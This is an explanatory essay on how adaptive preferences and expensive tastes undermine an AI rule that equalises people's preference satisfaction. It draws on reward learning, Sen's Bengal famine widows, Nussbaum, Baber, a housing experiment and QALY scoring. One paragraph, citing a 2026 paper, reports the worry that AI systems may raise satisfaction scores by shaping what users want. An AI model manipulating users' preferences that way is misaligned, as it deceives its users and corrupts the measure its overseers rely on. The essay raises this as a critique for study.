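# Adaptive preferences and expensive tastes: two obstacles to equal treatment by an AI that satisfies preferences

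## How an AI could treat people equally by satisfying their preferences

Adaptive preferences and expensive tastes are problems for the simple idea that treating people equally means satisfying their preferences to the same degree. Economists and political philosophers have argued about both since at least the early 1980s. The argument now matters for the design of AI because many AI systems learn what people want and act on it, and a system that serves more than one person has to weigh their wants against each other.

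An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person could get. People who have long gone without may come to want little and call themselves content. The economist Amartya Sen explained the good health that widows reported after the Bengal famine in this way. An expensive taste is one that takes more resources to satisfy than other people's tastes do, to the same degree. The standard example is someone who cannot be happy without plovers' eggs and old claret, and philosophers disagree about who should pay for them.

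### Value learners and reward functions

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, words or ratings and acts on the result. It represents these wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score for how much the person wants it. In one family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what someone does and searches for scores that would make those actions sensible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that developers use for language models. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, a program fits scores to many such picks, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring responses.

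The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability of choice. If r(y) and r(z) are a person's scores for two options, the chance that the person picks y is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

When two options have equal scores, the person has a predicted 50% chance of choosing either one. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The program works backwards from choices to scores, so if someone takes tea rather than coffee on 73 mornings out of 100, it scores tea one point above coffee. Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to both scores would not change the predictions.

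In practice, developers collect comparisons from many people and fit a single set of scores to all of them, which produces what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical" user. Where real people disagree, the fitting procedure settles the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the procedure ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. This eighteenth-century voting rule ranks an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. It tends to favour responses that almost everybody finds acceptable over responses with a narrower and more enthusiastic following. That may be a reasonable way to weigh people's preferences, but it follows from the statistical method, whether or not developers intended it.

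In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) want designers to face the choice openly. They distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. For social alignment they use the social welfare function from welfare economics, which combines the utilities of all members of society into one score for each option. Utility is the economists' name for the number that a reward function assigns. One common social welfare function adds up the utilities with equal weight, and another counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad function will do social harm even if the people who impose it mean well.

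### The equal-satisfaction rule

Some AI researchers have proposed a more literal kind of equality. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) consider systems in which software agents act for people whose interests conflict. They define egalitarianism in such a system as the aim "to minimize disparity across stakeholders with respect to satisfying their preferences", and contrast it with utilitarianism, which maximises total welfare however unequally it is distributed. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021), on combining many agents' judgements into one collective view, likewise treats equally distributed satisfaction as a concern of any egalitarian rule. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and adopted the 2020 definition,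 naming equal preference satisfaction as the goal (though they miscopied "minimize" as "maximizing"). They also listed other things an egalitarian might want to equalise, such as income or the ability to do certain things. Their survey found algorithms for helping the worst-off but none classified under egalitarianism itself, so equal satisfaction was at that point mostly a definition, without an established method for achieving it.

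It is easy to state exactly. Let preference satisfaction be the degree to which a person gets what they want, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Suppose person i needs d_i units of some resource to be fully satisfied, and that satisfaction rises in a straight line, so that someone who gets x_i units is satisfied to degree x_i / d_i. There are R units to share, fewer than the total that people need. The equal-satisfaction rule requires the same degree s for everyone, so each person must receive d_i × s. These shares have to add up to R, which gives

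s = R / Σd,

where Σd is the sum of everybody's needs. Shares are therefore proportional to demands: whoever wants twice as much gets twice as much.

Suppose an AI system manages a common fund of 100 units for Ana, Ben and Clara. Ana needs 20 units to have all she wants, Ben needs 60 and Clara needs 120. Together they need 200 units, so the AI can satisfy their preferences equally by giving each person half of what they need, which is 10 units for Ana, 30 for Ben and 60 for Clara.

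Ana once wanted 60 units, as Ben does, but years of getting very little have reduced that to 20. If she still wanted 60, the three people's wants would total 240 units, each person would get about 0.42 of what they wanted, and Ana would receive 25 units. Her adaptation has cut her share by 60%. Of the 15 units she lost, 5 went to Ben and 10 to Clara. Yet the system's measure has risen from 0.42 to 0.5 for all three, including Ana, so a designer who watched only that number would conclude that things had improved.

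Clara's taste has the opposite effect. If she needed only as many units as Ben to be equally satisfied, she would receive 43 units and everyone would reach 0.71. With her actual taste she receives 60, which leaves Ben with 13 fewer units and Ana with 4 fewer.

Under the rule that maximises total satisfaction, the system fills Ana's wants first, then Ben's, and gives Clara what is left, because one more unit raises Ana's satisfaction by 1/20, Ben's by 1/60 and Clara's by 1/120.

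| Rule and wants | Ana | Ben | Clara | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction, Ana wants 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 each |
| Equal satisfaction, Ana wants 60 | 25 | 25 | 50 | about 0.42 each |
| Greatest total, Ana wants 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1, 1 and 0.17 |

Clara is left at 0.17, so under this rule an expensive taste is a handicap. Ana gets everything she asks for, twice what equal satisfaction would give her. But adaptation costs her here too. With her old wants she would have tied with Ben for first place in the queue, and any way of splitting the 100 units between them would have given her at least 40. (The straight-line assumption makes these results starker than they would be if each further unit mattered a little less than the one before.)

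In this example, a rule that does the best it can for the worst-off person also produces equal satisfaction, because any other division pushes somebody below 0.5. The two rules can give different results when goods can't be divided. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, use "equitability", the standard term in the mathematics of fair division, for outcomes in which everyone has the same subjective utility. In their example, one person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third object, the second person gets the first object, and the remaining object is thrown away, each has exactly 35. The worst-off rule hands out all three objects and leaves the two people with 45 and 65. Both are better off than under equality, so anyone who insists on strict equality has to explain why the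 gap matters more than what each person loses.

People still seem drawn to equality. In the experiments that Hosseini and Khanna build on, small differences in outcome predicted what people called fair better than the absence of envy did, where envy means preferring another person's bundle to one's own. The four language models they tested, all from 2024, rarely produced the equal division when asked to devise a fair one, unless it was also free of envy. But when given a menu of divisions, two of them (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) consistently picked the equal one.

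### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

All these rules need a number for Ana that means the same thing as the same number for Ben. Choices do not supply it.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two groups of equal size who face options a and b. In the first group, 90% prefer a. In the second, 70% prefer b. Suppose that every preference has strength 1, counted as positive if it favours a and negative if it favours b. The first group contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, for a total of 0.4, so a wins. Now suppose that people in the second group feel three times as strongly. Their contribution becomes −1.2, the total becomes −0.4, and b wins. Everyone would make the same choices in both cases, so the designer could not tell from any record of choices, however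 long, which case is real. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey conclude that whoever adds up the preferences is free to choose the scale.

How consistently people choose an option may show how strongly they prefer it. Someone who takes tea 99 times out of 100 presumably cares more than someone who takes it 60 times, and the Bradley–Terry formula relies on this idea. Gölz and colleagues point out that with many repeated comparisons from the same person, the formula would recover that person's utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference. But this works only because their model multiplies everyone's utility gaps by the same number, β, which represents how reliably people choose the option they prefer. The data determine only the product of β and the gap, so doubling β and halving the gap would leave every predicted choice unchanged. If people differ in β, we could therefore mistake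 decisiveness for strong preferences and indecision for weak ones.

Most training data contain even less information than this. Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison from each person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between two fiercely opposed camps, since both produce a 50–50 record. An egalitarian would want to treat the two very differently. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of types in the population, and so to pursue an egalitarian objective. However, the strengths of people's preferences are still measured in the units of whatever model of choice the designer assumed.

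The designer therefore has to pick a scale, and the obvious choice is to put everybody on the same one, from 0 to 1. Halpern and colleagues assume utilities within that range, as do Gölz and colleagues, who observe that this is a weaker assumption than stretching each person's scores to fill the range. The equal-satisfaction rule needs the stretching, which puts everyone at 0 when they have nothing and at 1 when they have everything they want. Stretching assumes that complete fulfilment is worth as much to Ana, who wants 20 units, as to Clara, who wants 120. It also assumes that having nothing is equally bad for both, which would be hard to believe if Ana's units were medicine and Clara's were wine. Finally, it ties the top of each person's scale to that person's wants, which is why Ana's measured satisfaction could rise while her share fell.

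Another scale would fit their choices just as well. Suppose that a unit does the same amount of good to whoever receives it. Equality would then mean 33 units each, but Ana has no use for more than 20, so the shares would be 20, 40 and 40. Ana gets twice as much as before and Clara a third less, yet none of their choices gives a reason to prefer one scale over the other. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey say that when a planner puts all utilities on a common range and averages them, the result does not maximise average utility in any meaningful sense. Likewise, a planner who equalises utilities on such a range does not make them equal in any meaningful sense.

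Comparisons between people need not be arbitrary. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare someone who would find it inconvenient to wear a mask with someone who would fall severely ill if the first person did not wear one. Almost everyone would give the second person's preference more weight. They claim that such a comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory cannot provide. If they are right, choosing a 0-to-1 scale is a moral decision, although it looks like a choice of units.

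### The case against preferences as the target

Even after settling on a scale, a designer could align the system with the wrong thing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. Revealed preferences are those that a person's behaviour shows. Their practical advantages are that the system can observe behaviour and that welfare economists have studied the approach for decades. Their practical weakness is that a great many reward functions are consistent with any one pattern of behaviour.

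Gabriel's deeper objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And their preferences adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that a person who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone with better luck. Gabriel concludes that an AI that responds to such preferences acts on "heavily compromised" data that reflect entrenched discrimination. In Ana's case, the system reads her 20 units correctly, but that number results from the treatment that an egalitarian would want to put right.

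The argument includes no estimate of how far people's preferences actually adapt, and the seriousness of the problem depends largely on that. If Ana's wants had fallen only from 60 to 55, her share would have fallen from 25 units to a little over 23, and a designer might reasonably ignore the drop.

One remedy is to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Gabriel thinks this would remove many errors, though it would put a filter between the system and what it observes, but doubts that it would do much about harmful or unethical wants, since a well-informed person can still have them. If Ana wants 20 units because she wrongly believes that people like her can expect no more, learning the facts might bring her back to 60. If she has simply come to want less, there may be no false belief to correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues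 argue that when preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old, so a designer can't use the ideal of an informed chooser to decide which set to serve. The designer could average Ana's earlier and present wants, which would credit her with wanting 40 units and award her 18, but would need a reason to weight the two equally.

Gabriel finds interests more promising. These are things that are good for a person whether or not they want them, such as health, education and security. People agree fairly widely on the core interests, but this does not settle how to trade off one person's interests against another's. Gabriel ultimately favours fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

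Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target of alignment. They describe the dominant "preferentist" approach as four assumptions: that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, that rational agents ought to do so, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. The usual theoretical support for the fourth is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the people and the AI all obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the AI follows every preference the people share, then the AI must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the problem of comparing people's utilities returns. Its requirement that the AI follow shared preferences also conflicts with strict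 equality. In Hosseini and Khanna's example, a strictly egalitarian AI would choose 35 for each of two people, even though both prefer an outcome of 45 and 65.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and preferences would still serve as information. The researchers add that much current training already works this way, whatever its practitioners call it, because the people who compare responses mostly judge whether a response is helpful or harmless and seldom report what they want for themselves.

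Several works from 2026 also criticise preference satisfaction as the goal of alignment. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence for alignment but "not its final standard". *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences, arguing that even coherent and legitimate ones often lead societies into dysfunction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds a problem specific to systems that talk with people every day. These systems help form the preferences they satisfy, so a high satisfaction score could mean that a system respects its users or that it has taught them to want what it offers. However, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined a sample of alignment papers and found that the vast majority of the technical approaches still use some form of utility maximisation.

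A system that gives Ana what she asks for takes her word about her own life, an advantage that the alternatives struggle to match. Crediting her with 60 units of wants when she asks for 20 disregards her word, and it becomes paternalism if the system then steers how she uses them, for her own good and without her agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this risk, and their good assistant informs people and leaves hard choices to them. But advising Ana doesn't settle how to divide a fund among three people. For that, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on terms that everyone affected could accept, and someone who has learned to expect little may accept very little. They can reply that the test is what nobody could reasonably reject, rather than what people put up with, but then somebody has to judge how much it would be reasonable for Ana to want.

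## Widows who reported good health after the Bengal famine

Ana is invented, but economists and philosophers have argued for about forty years over real people whose answers resembled hers. A famine in Bengal killed between 1.5 and 3 million people in 1943. The following year, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the health of villagers at Singur, near Calcutta, where it ran a rural health centre. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) counts this as India's first public health survey. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), which is more than 300 pages long. The survey became famous because Sen picked out one comparison from it.

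*Commodities and Capabilities* (Sen, 1985) compares how widowers and widows in the survey judged their own health. Among the widowers, 48.5% called themselves ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. For "indifferent" alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero, so 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows said they were ill. Nearly the whole gap comes from the answer "indifferent", which is vaguer than "ill" and leaves people more room to decide what counts as a complaint.

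Sen did not believe that the widows were healthier. Traditional custom could require a Hindu widow to shave her head, dress in plain white, eat at most two meals a day and avoid social gatherings, and she was not supposed to remarry. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) reports that Indian statistics by the 1980s showed disadvantages for women in general. Women were ill more often than men and used medical services less, and girls were more often undernourished than boys in the same village, sometimes in the same family. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) adds that India had 972 women for every 1,000 men in 1901 and only 935 by 1981.

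This is good evidence that Indian women were deprived, but it is only indirect evidence about the widows of Singur. The higher death rates that Sen reports for women disappear after the age of 35, and many widows are older than that. The famine figures are also inconclusive. One survey of people receiving cooked food found that more of their male relatives had died. Sen explains that this was probably misleading because relief officials were suspicious of able-bodied men, so more of the people questioned were women, and a woman's immediate family usually has more male than female relatives, since it includes her husband. Fuller data suggest that the split between male and female deaths was much the same in the famine as in ordinary times. Sen's reading of the Singur answers is therefore based on what people generally knew about widows' lives, not on a medical examination of the women who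 answered.

### Why Sen distrusts satisfaction and desire

Economists use "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices reveal. Sen asks whether each could be what makes a life go well, or at least a reliable measure of how well it goes.

He accepts that happiness is valuable, but not that it is the only valuable thing. Someone who is poor, overworked and ill may be content because religion or propaganda has taught them to be, but we would not say they are doing well. Happiness is also a poor measure of other valuable things, because people can learn to be happy without something they still value.

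Desire is closer to valuing, but desiring something takes some hope. Sen thinks that people at the bottom of an unequal society protect themselves from disappointment by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Their desires are then poor evidence of what they would value "on serious and fearless reflection". Sen accepts that we might be able to compare the strength of two people's desires, which some economists thought impossible, but he objects that the comparison would always be distorted against those at the bottom. Choices are no better, because they provide no comparison between people at all. The designer faced this difficulty with Ana, Ben and Clara.

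Defenders of utility often reply that it is paternalistic to overrule what people feel or want. Sen answers that a person's evaluation of their own life differs from their happiness or their desires. A widow might feel content and still judge, if asked, that her life would be better without constant fatigue. Acting on that judgement would not be paternalistic, even though it would mean setting her contentment aside. This is a good answer, but it relies on her reflective judgement having survived the deprivation that dulled her desires. Sen also says that deprived people may come to accept the established order as legitimate.

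Sen also describes how low expectations can cost a person something in practice. He treats a family as two people who gain by cooperating but have to bargain over the result, and he argues that whoever attaches less value to their own well-being will tend to get a worse deal. A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a husband and wife have 100 units to share and get nothing if they fail to agree. A standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximises the product of their gains. If each cares only about their own share and the wife gets x, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at 50. Now suppose she has learnt to give her own share a weight of three-quarters and her husband's a weight of one-quarter. The product becomes

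(0.75x + 0.25(100 − x)) × (100 − x),

which is largest when x is 25. She loses half her share although nobody has cheated her. (Sen commits himself only to the direction of the effect, not to Nash's formula.) A wife who put the same weight on her husband's comfort out of unforced love would also end up with 25, so the division alone can't tell us whether anything has gone wrong.

### Elster on origins, Nussbaum on content

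In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster locates the fault in how the preference came about. His example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. Elster thinks this shows that something is wrong with the theory of welfare. The theory uses the fox's preference to help determine which outcome is best, but the limits on what he could get had already determined that preference.

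Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from other changes of preference in response to circumstances. In his account, an adaptive preference arises through a causal process that the person is unaware of and that relieves the tension of wanting what they can't have. In character planning, which the Stoics recommended, someone sees what is possible and deliberately trains their desires to fit. Both may leave a person wanting the same thing, but Elster expects that planners will usually think better of what they can have, while people with adaptive preferences will usually think worse of what they can't, and often more so than they need to. Elster also separates adaptation from learning. Someone who tries both town and country and settles on the town has learnt something, and the preference should survive if their options later change. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option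 the person couldn't have becomes available.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that we shouldn't judge a preference by its origins. Most of us once had ambitions, such as singing opera or flying like a bird, that we dropped without noticing when they proved hopeless, and we are no worse off for it. The fable of the fox and the grapes also doesn't fit people who never wanted what they lack. Nussbaum describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with other people's. They hadn't given up a desire for clean water, because they had never known anything else.

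Nussbaum finds the fault in the content of the preference, so she needs a standard outside preferences to identify it. Her standard is a list of ten central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, including living a life of normal length and having good health. She considers an adaptation troubling when it leads someone to accept less than a minimum level of one of these capabilities. She thinks governments should provide the capabilities but leave people free not to use them.

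Elster, Nussbaum and Sen can disagree about the same widow. Suppose she thought hard about her prospects at 25 and trained herself to want little. Elster has no objection to her preference, because she planned it. Nussbaum still objects if she goes hungry for lack of any alternative. Sen need not fault the preference, since he says it makes good sense for someone in her position to take pleasure in small mercies. He objects when somebody else uses her contentment to measure how well off she is, and so to decide what she should get. Sen's objection matters most for the equal-satisfaction rule, because it holds whether or not we can find out how her wants were formed. We would need Nussbaum's standard to decide what to give her instead. Elster's test would be the hardest for a value learner to apply, because it depends on a process that even the person concerned did not notice. It might also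 condemn too much, since some unnoticed adaptation may deserve respect, perhaps including that of disabled patients who rate their lives higher than the public rates them.

### Other explanations for the widows' answers

The surveyors asked the widows to judge their health, not to say what they wanted, so we should ask whether the survey recorded any preferences before asking what is wrong with them. To infer the widows' preferences from their answers, we have to suppose that they were unwell and that years of deprivation had lowered the standard by which they judged themselves.

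The comparison with widowers may mislead. Men could remarry and widows mostly could not, so the men who were still widowers in 1944 may have been unusually old, poor or sick. The widows probably included many younger women whose older husbands had died. These differences would lead the men to report more ill health even if the women had not adapted to theirs. Married women of the same age would be a better comparison group.

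The widows may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked. Sen mentions reports that rural Indian women, when asked about their own welfare, found the question unintelligible or answered about their family's welfare instead. A widow might also have thought it shameful to complain to an official, or feared that her relatives would hear about it.

Some widows may not have known that they were ill. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's own reports of hypertension and lung disease with their diagnostic test results, and found that the reports substantially understated both. A woman who reports good health because she doesn't know she has high blood pressure lacks information that someone could give her, but she hasn't lowered her wants to fit her circumstances.

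Other widows may have known they were in poor health and seen no point in saying so. The economist Bina Agarwal argued in a 1997 article on bargaining within families that Sen overstates how often women fail to perceive their own interests. Women who comply in public often resist in private, for instance by hiding money or food, and may comply only because they expect open protest to fail. If so, they already understand their interests and need more power to pursue them.

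Later Indian surveys partly support Sen and partly contradict him. Sen (2002), in *Health*, reports that people in Kerala, who live longest, report far more illness than people in Bihar, whose lives are much shorter. Kerala's people also have more schooling and more contact with doctors, so they may be better at recognising disease and readier to mention it. But if deprivation made people stop noticing illness, we would also expect the least educated to report the least. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2009 using three national surveys and found that people with no education reported more sickness and worse health than the most educated. *Morbidity in India since 1944* found no other published test of Sen's view on Indian data.

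These findings are compatible if people judge their health by the standards of those around them. Within one place, the poor are sicker and report it, but the standard differs between places. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) gives this some support. It controlled for actual health using objective indicators of disability and illness, and found that region generally had a significant effect on how older women perceived their health. Widows do sometimes report illness. In a national survey of Indians aged 45 and over in 2017–18, more widows than widowers had several chronic conditions. Self-reports can be badly wrong, as Sen says, but they do not always hide deprivation, and the Singur figures are an extreme case.

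### Baber's objection

Harriet Baber, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), doubts that most of the standard examples involve adapted preferences. One of Nussbaum's cases is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades without protest while men moved on to better-paid work. Baber replies that putting up with low pay is not the same as preferring it. To prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it when both are available, and Jayamma was never offered better pay. She sensibly took the best package on offer. A wife who stays with a violent husband may likewise prefer a home with violence to destitution while preferring a home without violence to both.

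If Baber is right, such cases do not count against satisfying preferences. Jayamma's strongest preferences are unsatisfied, so she is badly off even when welfare is measured by preferences, and she would gain from better options. An observer who infers her wants from what she accepts is mistaken. In the earlier example, Ana would still want 60 units but ask for 20 because she expected no more. The equal-satisfaction rule would work as intended if somebody found out that she wanted 60.

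Baber's argument is persuasive about Jayamma, but less so about the women without clean water. Baber can say, probably correctly, that they would have chosen clean water if someone had offered it. But they came to demand it only after a programme had urged them to think differently, and it is hard to tell whether the programme uncovered a preference or created one. (The same doubt applies to the films that researchers later used to raise poor farmers' aspirations.) And if somebody still chose the worse option after a real and well-understood offer, Baber would have to accept that she preferred it and that getting it made her better off, a conclusion Nussbaum would not accept.

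The philosopher Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She agrees that outsiders often mistake a lack of options for a defect in the person. But she still calls preferences adaptive if they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change after reflection and under better conditions. Calling a preference adaptive is therefore a prediction, which the person can prove wrong. One way to test it with the Singur widows would be to offer them free, private treatment and see who comes. Widows who had silently wanted treatment would come, and those who did not know they were ill might come once a doctor had told them.

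### Slum dwellers who received a house

An experiment in Latin America tested how closely poor people's satisfaction follows their living conditions. The charity TECHO builds simple houses for families in slums, whose homes typically have dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. The new house is 6 metres by 3, with insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. It costs under $1,000, and the family pays a tenth. TECHO could not build for everyone, so it chose families by lottery. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, followed 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered 57% of them a house, and about 85% of those households accepted. The others who were offered one could not afford their share.

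Because the charity reached some settlements earlier than others, families in the earlier group had been in their houses for 24 months on average when interviewers returned, and families in the later group for 16. Without mentioning TECHO, the interviewers asked how satisfied people were with their floor, walls, roof and protection from rain, and with their family's quality of life in that house. The table shows the percentage who were satisfied or very satisfied. Galiani and colleagues estimated the percentages for families who won the lottery by adding the effect of the offer to the average among families who lost.

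| Satisfied with | No offer | After 16 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53 | 73 | 61 |
| Floor | 37 | 57 | 52 |
| Walls | 30 | 59 | 43 |
| Roof | 32 | 61 | 49 |
| Protection from rain | 29 | 54 | 42 |

An offer of a house raised satisfaction with quality of life by 20 percentage points at 16 months but by only 8 at 24 months, so 60% of the gain had disappeared. Galiani and colleagues conclude that people got used to their houses. The families had not become poorer, and interviewers rated the floors, roofs and windows about as highly in the older houses as in the newer ones, though the walls may have worn slightly.

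The fading is less certain than the initial gain, because chance decided who received a house but not how long they had lived in it. The 16-month and 24-month figures come from different settlements, and nobody interviewed the same family at both points. The two groups of settlements did look alike before building began, which helps. The estimated loss of 12 points has a margin of error of about 10 in either direction, so the fading could have been slight. It was probably not complete, since Galiani and colleagues could reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the whole gain had gone by 24 months. The number also moved for reasons that had nothing to do with houses. Among families who lost the lottery, the share satisfied with their quality of life rose from about a quarter to 53% between the two surveys, more than the effect of a house. (Part of this rise is artificial, since Galiani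 and colleagues counted 84 missing answers in El Salvador as "satisfied". Without that step the initial gain is 26 points and 63% of it fades.)

The fading would be a serious problem for an AI that equalises satisfaction. It would see a gap of 20 points between families who had been offered a house and those who had not at 16 months, and a gap of 8 points at 24 months. It would conclude that the families still living under cardboard needed help less urgently, although their homes had not improved.

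However, the experiment does not show that poor people learn to be content with deprivation. Before TECHO arrived, only about one family in six was satisfied with its walls or with its protection from rain, even though these families were extremely poor and many had presumably lived that way for years. The fading shows people getting used to an improvement, whereas the Singur argument depends on people getting used to hardship. German data that Galiani and colleagues cite suggest that people can do the first without the second. One study found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. Another found that satisfaction fell when people dropped below the poverty line, with little sign that they adapted while they stayed there.

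### What equal reported satisfaction would have given the widows

Suppose an AI system had run a clinic at Singur for 1,000 widows and 1,000 widowers, and had tried to make the two groups equally satisfied with their health. Suppose also that each treatment changed one person's answer from "ill" or "indifferent" to a good one. At the start, 485 men and 25 women would have given one of those two answers, so the system would give the first 460 treatments to men. If it had no more than 460 to give, no widow would receive any. A system that maximised total satisfaction would help the widows little more, because it would find at most 25 of them to treat.

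If the widows were in fact as sick as the widowers, those 460 treatments would leave 25 sick men and 485 sick women, but the system would record 25 complaints from each group and report that it had achieved equality. If the widows were as healthy as they said, the same treatments would be exactly what an egalitarian should want. The widows' answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

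A medical examination would distinguish the cases, and it need not override anyone's judgement, since a widow who learns she is anaemic can still refuse treatment. The system could then help women who had not known they were ill and those who had known but saw no point in saying so. It would still have to decide what to do about a widow who knew she was ill, could have had treatment and did not want it. The survey does not show how many of the widows were like that.

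## Disabled patients who rate their lives higher than the public does

Health systems have limited budgets and must choose between treatments for very different conditions. To do so, they need a number for how much worse a year without the use of one's legs, for example, is than a year in full health. No test can measure this the way a blood test can detect a widow's anaemia, so they ask people, and the answer depends partly on whom they ask. Patients often rate life with a condition higher than members of the public do when they imagine having it, a pattern known as the disability paradox. As in the Singur survey, people whom outsiders expect to be badly off say they are not, but here they may well be right.

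### How health systems score a state of health

The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, explains that analysts multiply the years a patient can expect to live by a score for their health, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ten years at a score of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. A treatment that costs £60,000 and adds 3 QALYs costs £20,000 per QALY, and a health system can compare treatments for asthma, cancer and blindness by their cost per QALY.

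In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to buy. Its preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each of these five areas, which makes 3,125 possible states of health. Patients report which state they are in, but the score for that state is based on the general public's judgment of how bad it is. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states using time trade-off. In this method, people imagine living in a state for ten years, then say how many years of full health would be just as good. Someone who answers seven gives the state a score of 0.7. A statistical model then estimates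 scores for the states that nobody valued. The worst state scored −0.567, which means that people thought it worse than being dead.

Health authorities disagree about whose scores to use. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) restates the requirement that scores come from a representative sample of the British public. Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new scores. Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits instead prefers scores from people who have the condition, on the grounds that they know it best, according to *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (2022). *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?* (2021) reports that German decision-makers do not accept scores based on the general population either.

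The most common argument for asking the public is that taxpayers fund the treatment. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 papers on the dispute. They reply that this argument is about who should control the budget, not how good or bad a condition is. They lean towards asking patients, who are better informed, though they add that patients can deceive themselves. An argument from insurance is harder to dismiss. Healthy people who pay into a health system are buying cover against conditions they may one day have, so perhaps the preferences they have while healthy should count. But if they expect a condition to be much worse than it would be, they are buying the wrong cover.

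### How far patients and the public differ

The gap between patients' and the public's ratings is smaller and less certain than the debate suggests. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 78 estimates from 33 articles and found essentially no difference, even when patients were rating their own health. Peeters's *Mind the gap* (2011) includes a later meta-analysis of 30 studies, written with Anne Stiggelbout, in which patients did give higher scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.05 with time trade-off and 0.04 when people marked a point on a line.

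The gap disappeared with a third method, the standard gamble, in which people choose between living with the condition for certain and a gamble that leads to either full health or death. The score is the chance of full health at which they have no preference between the two. Peeters thinks dislike of risk may push everybody's scores towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a gap.

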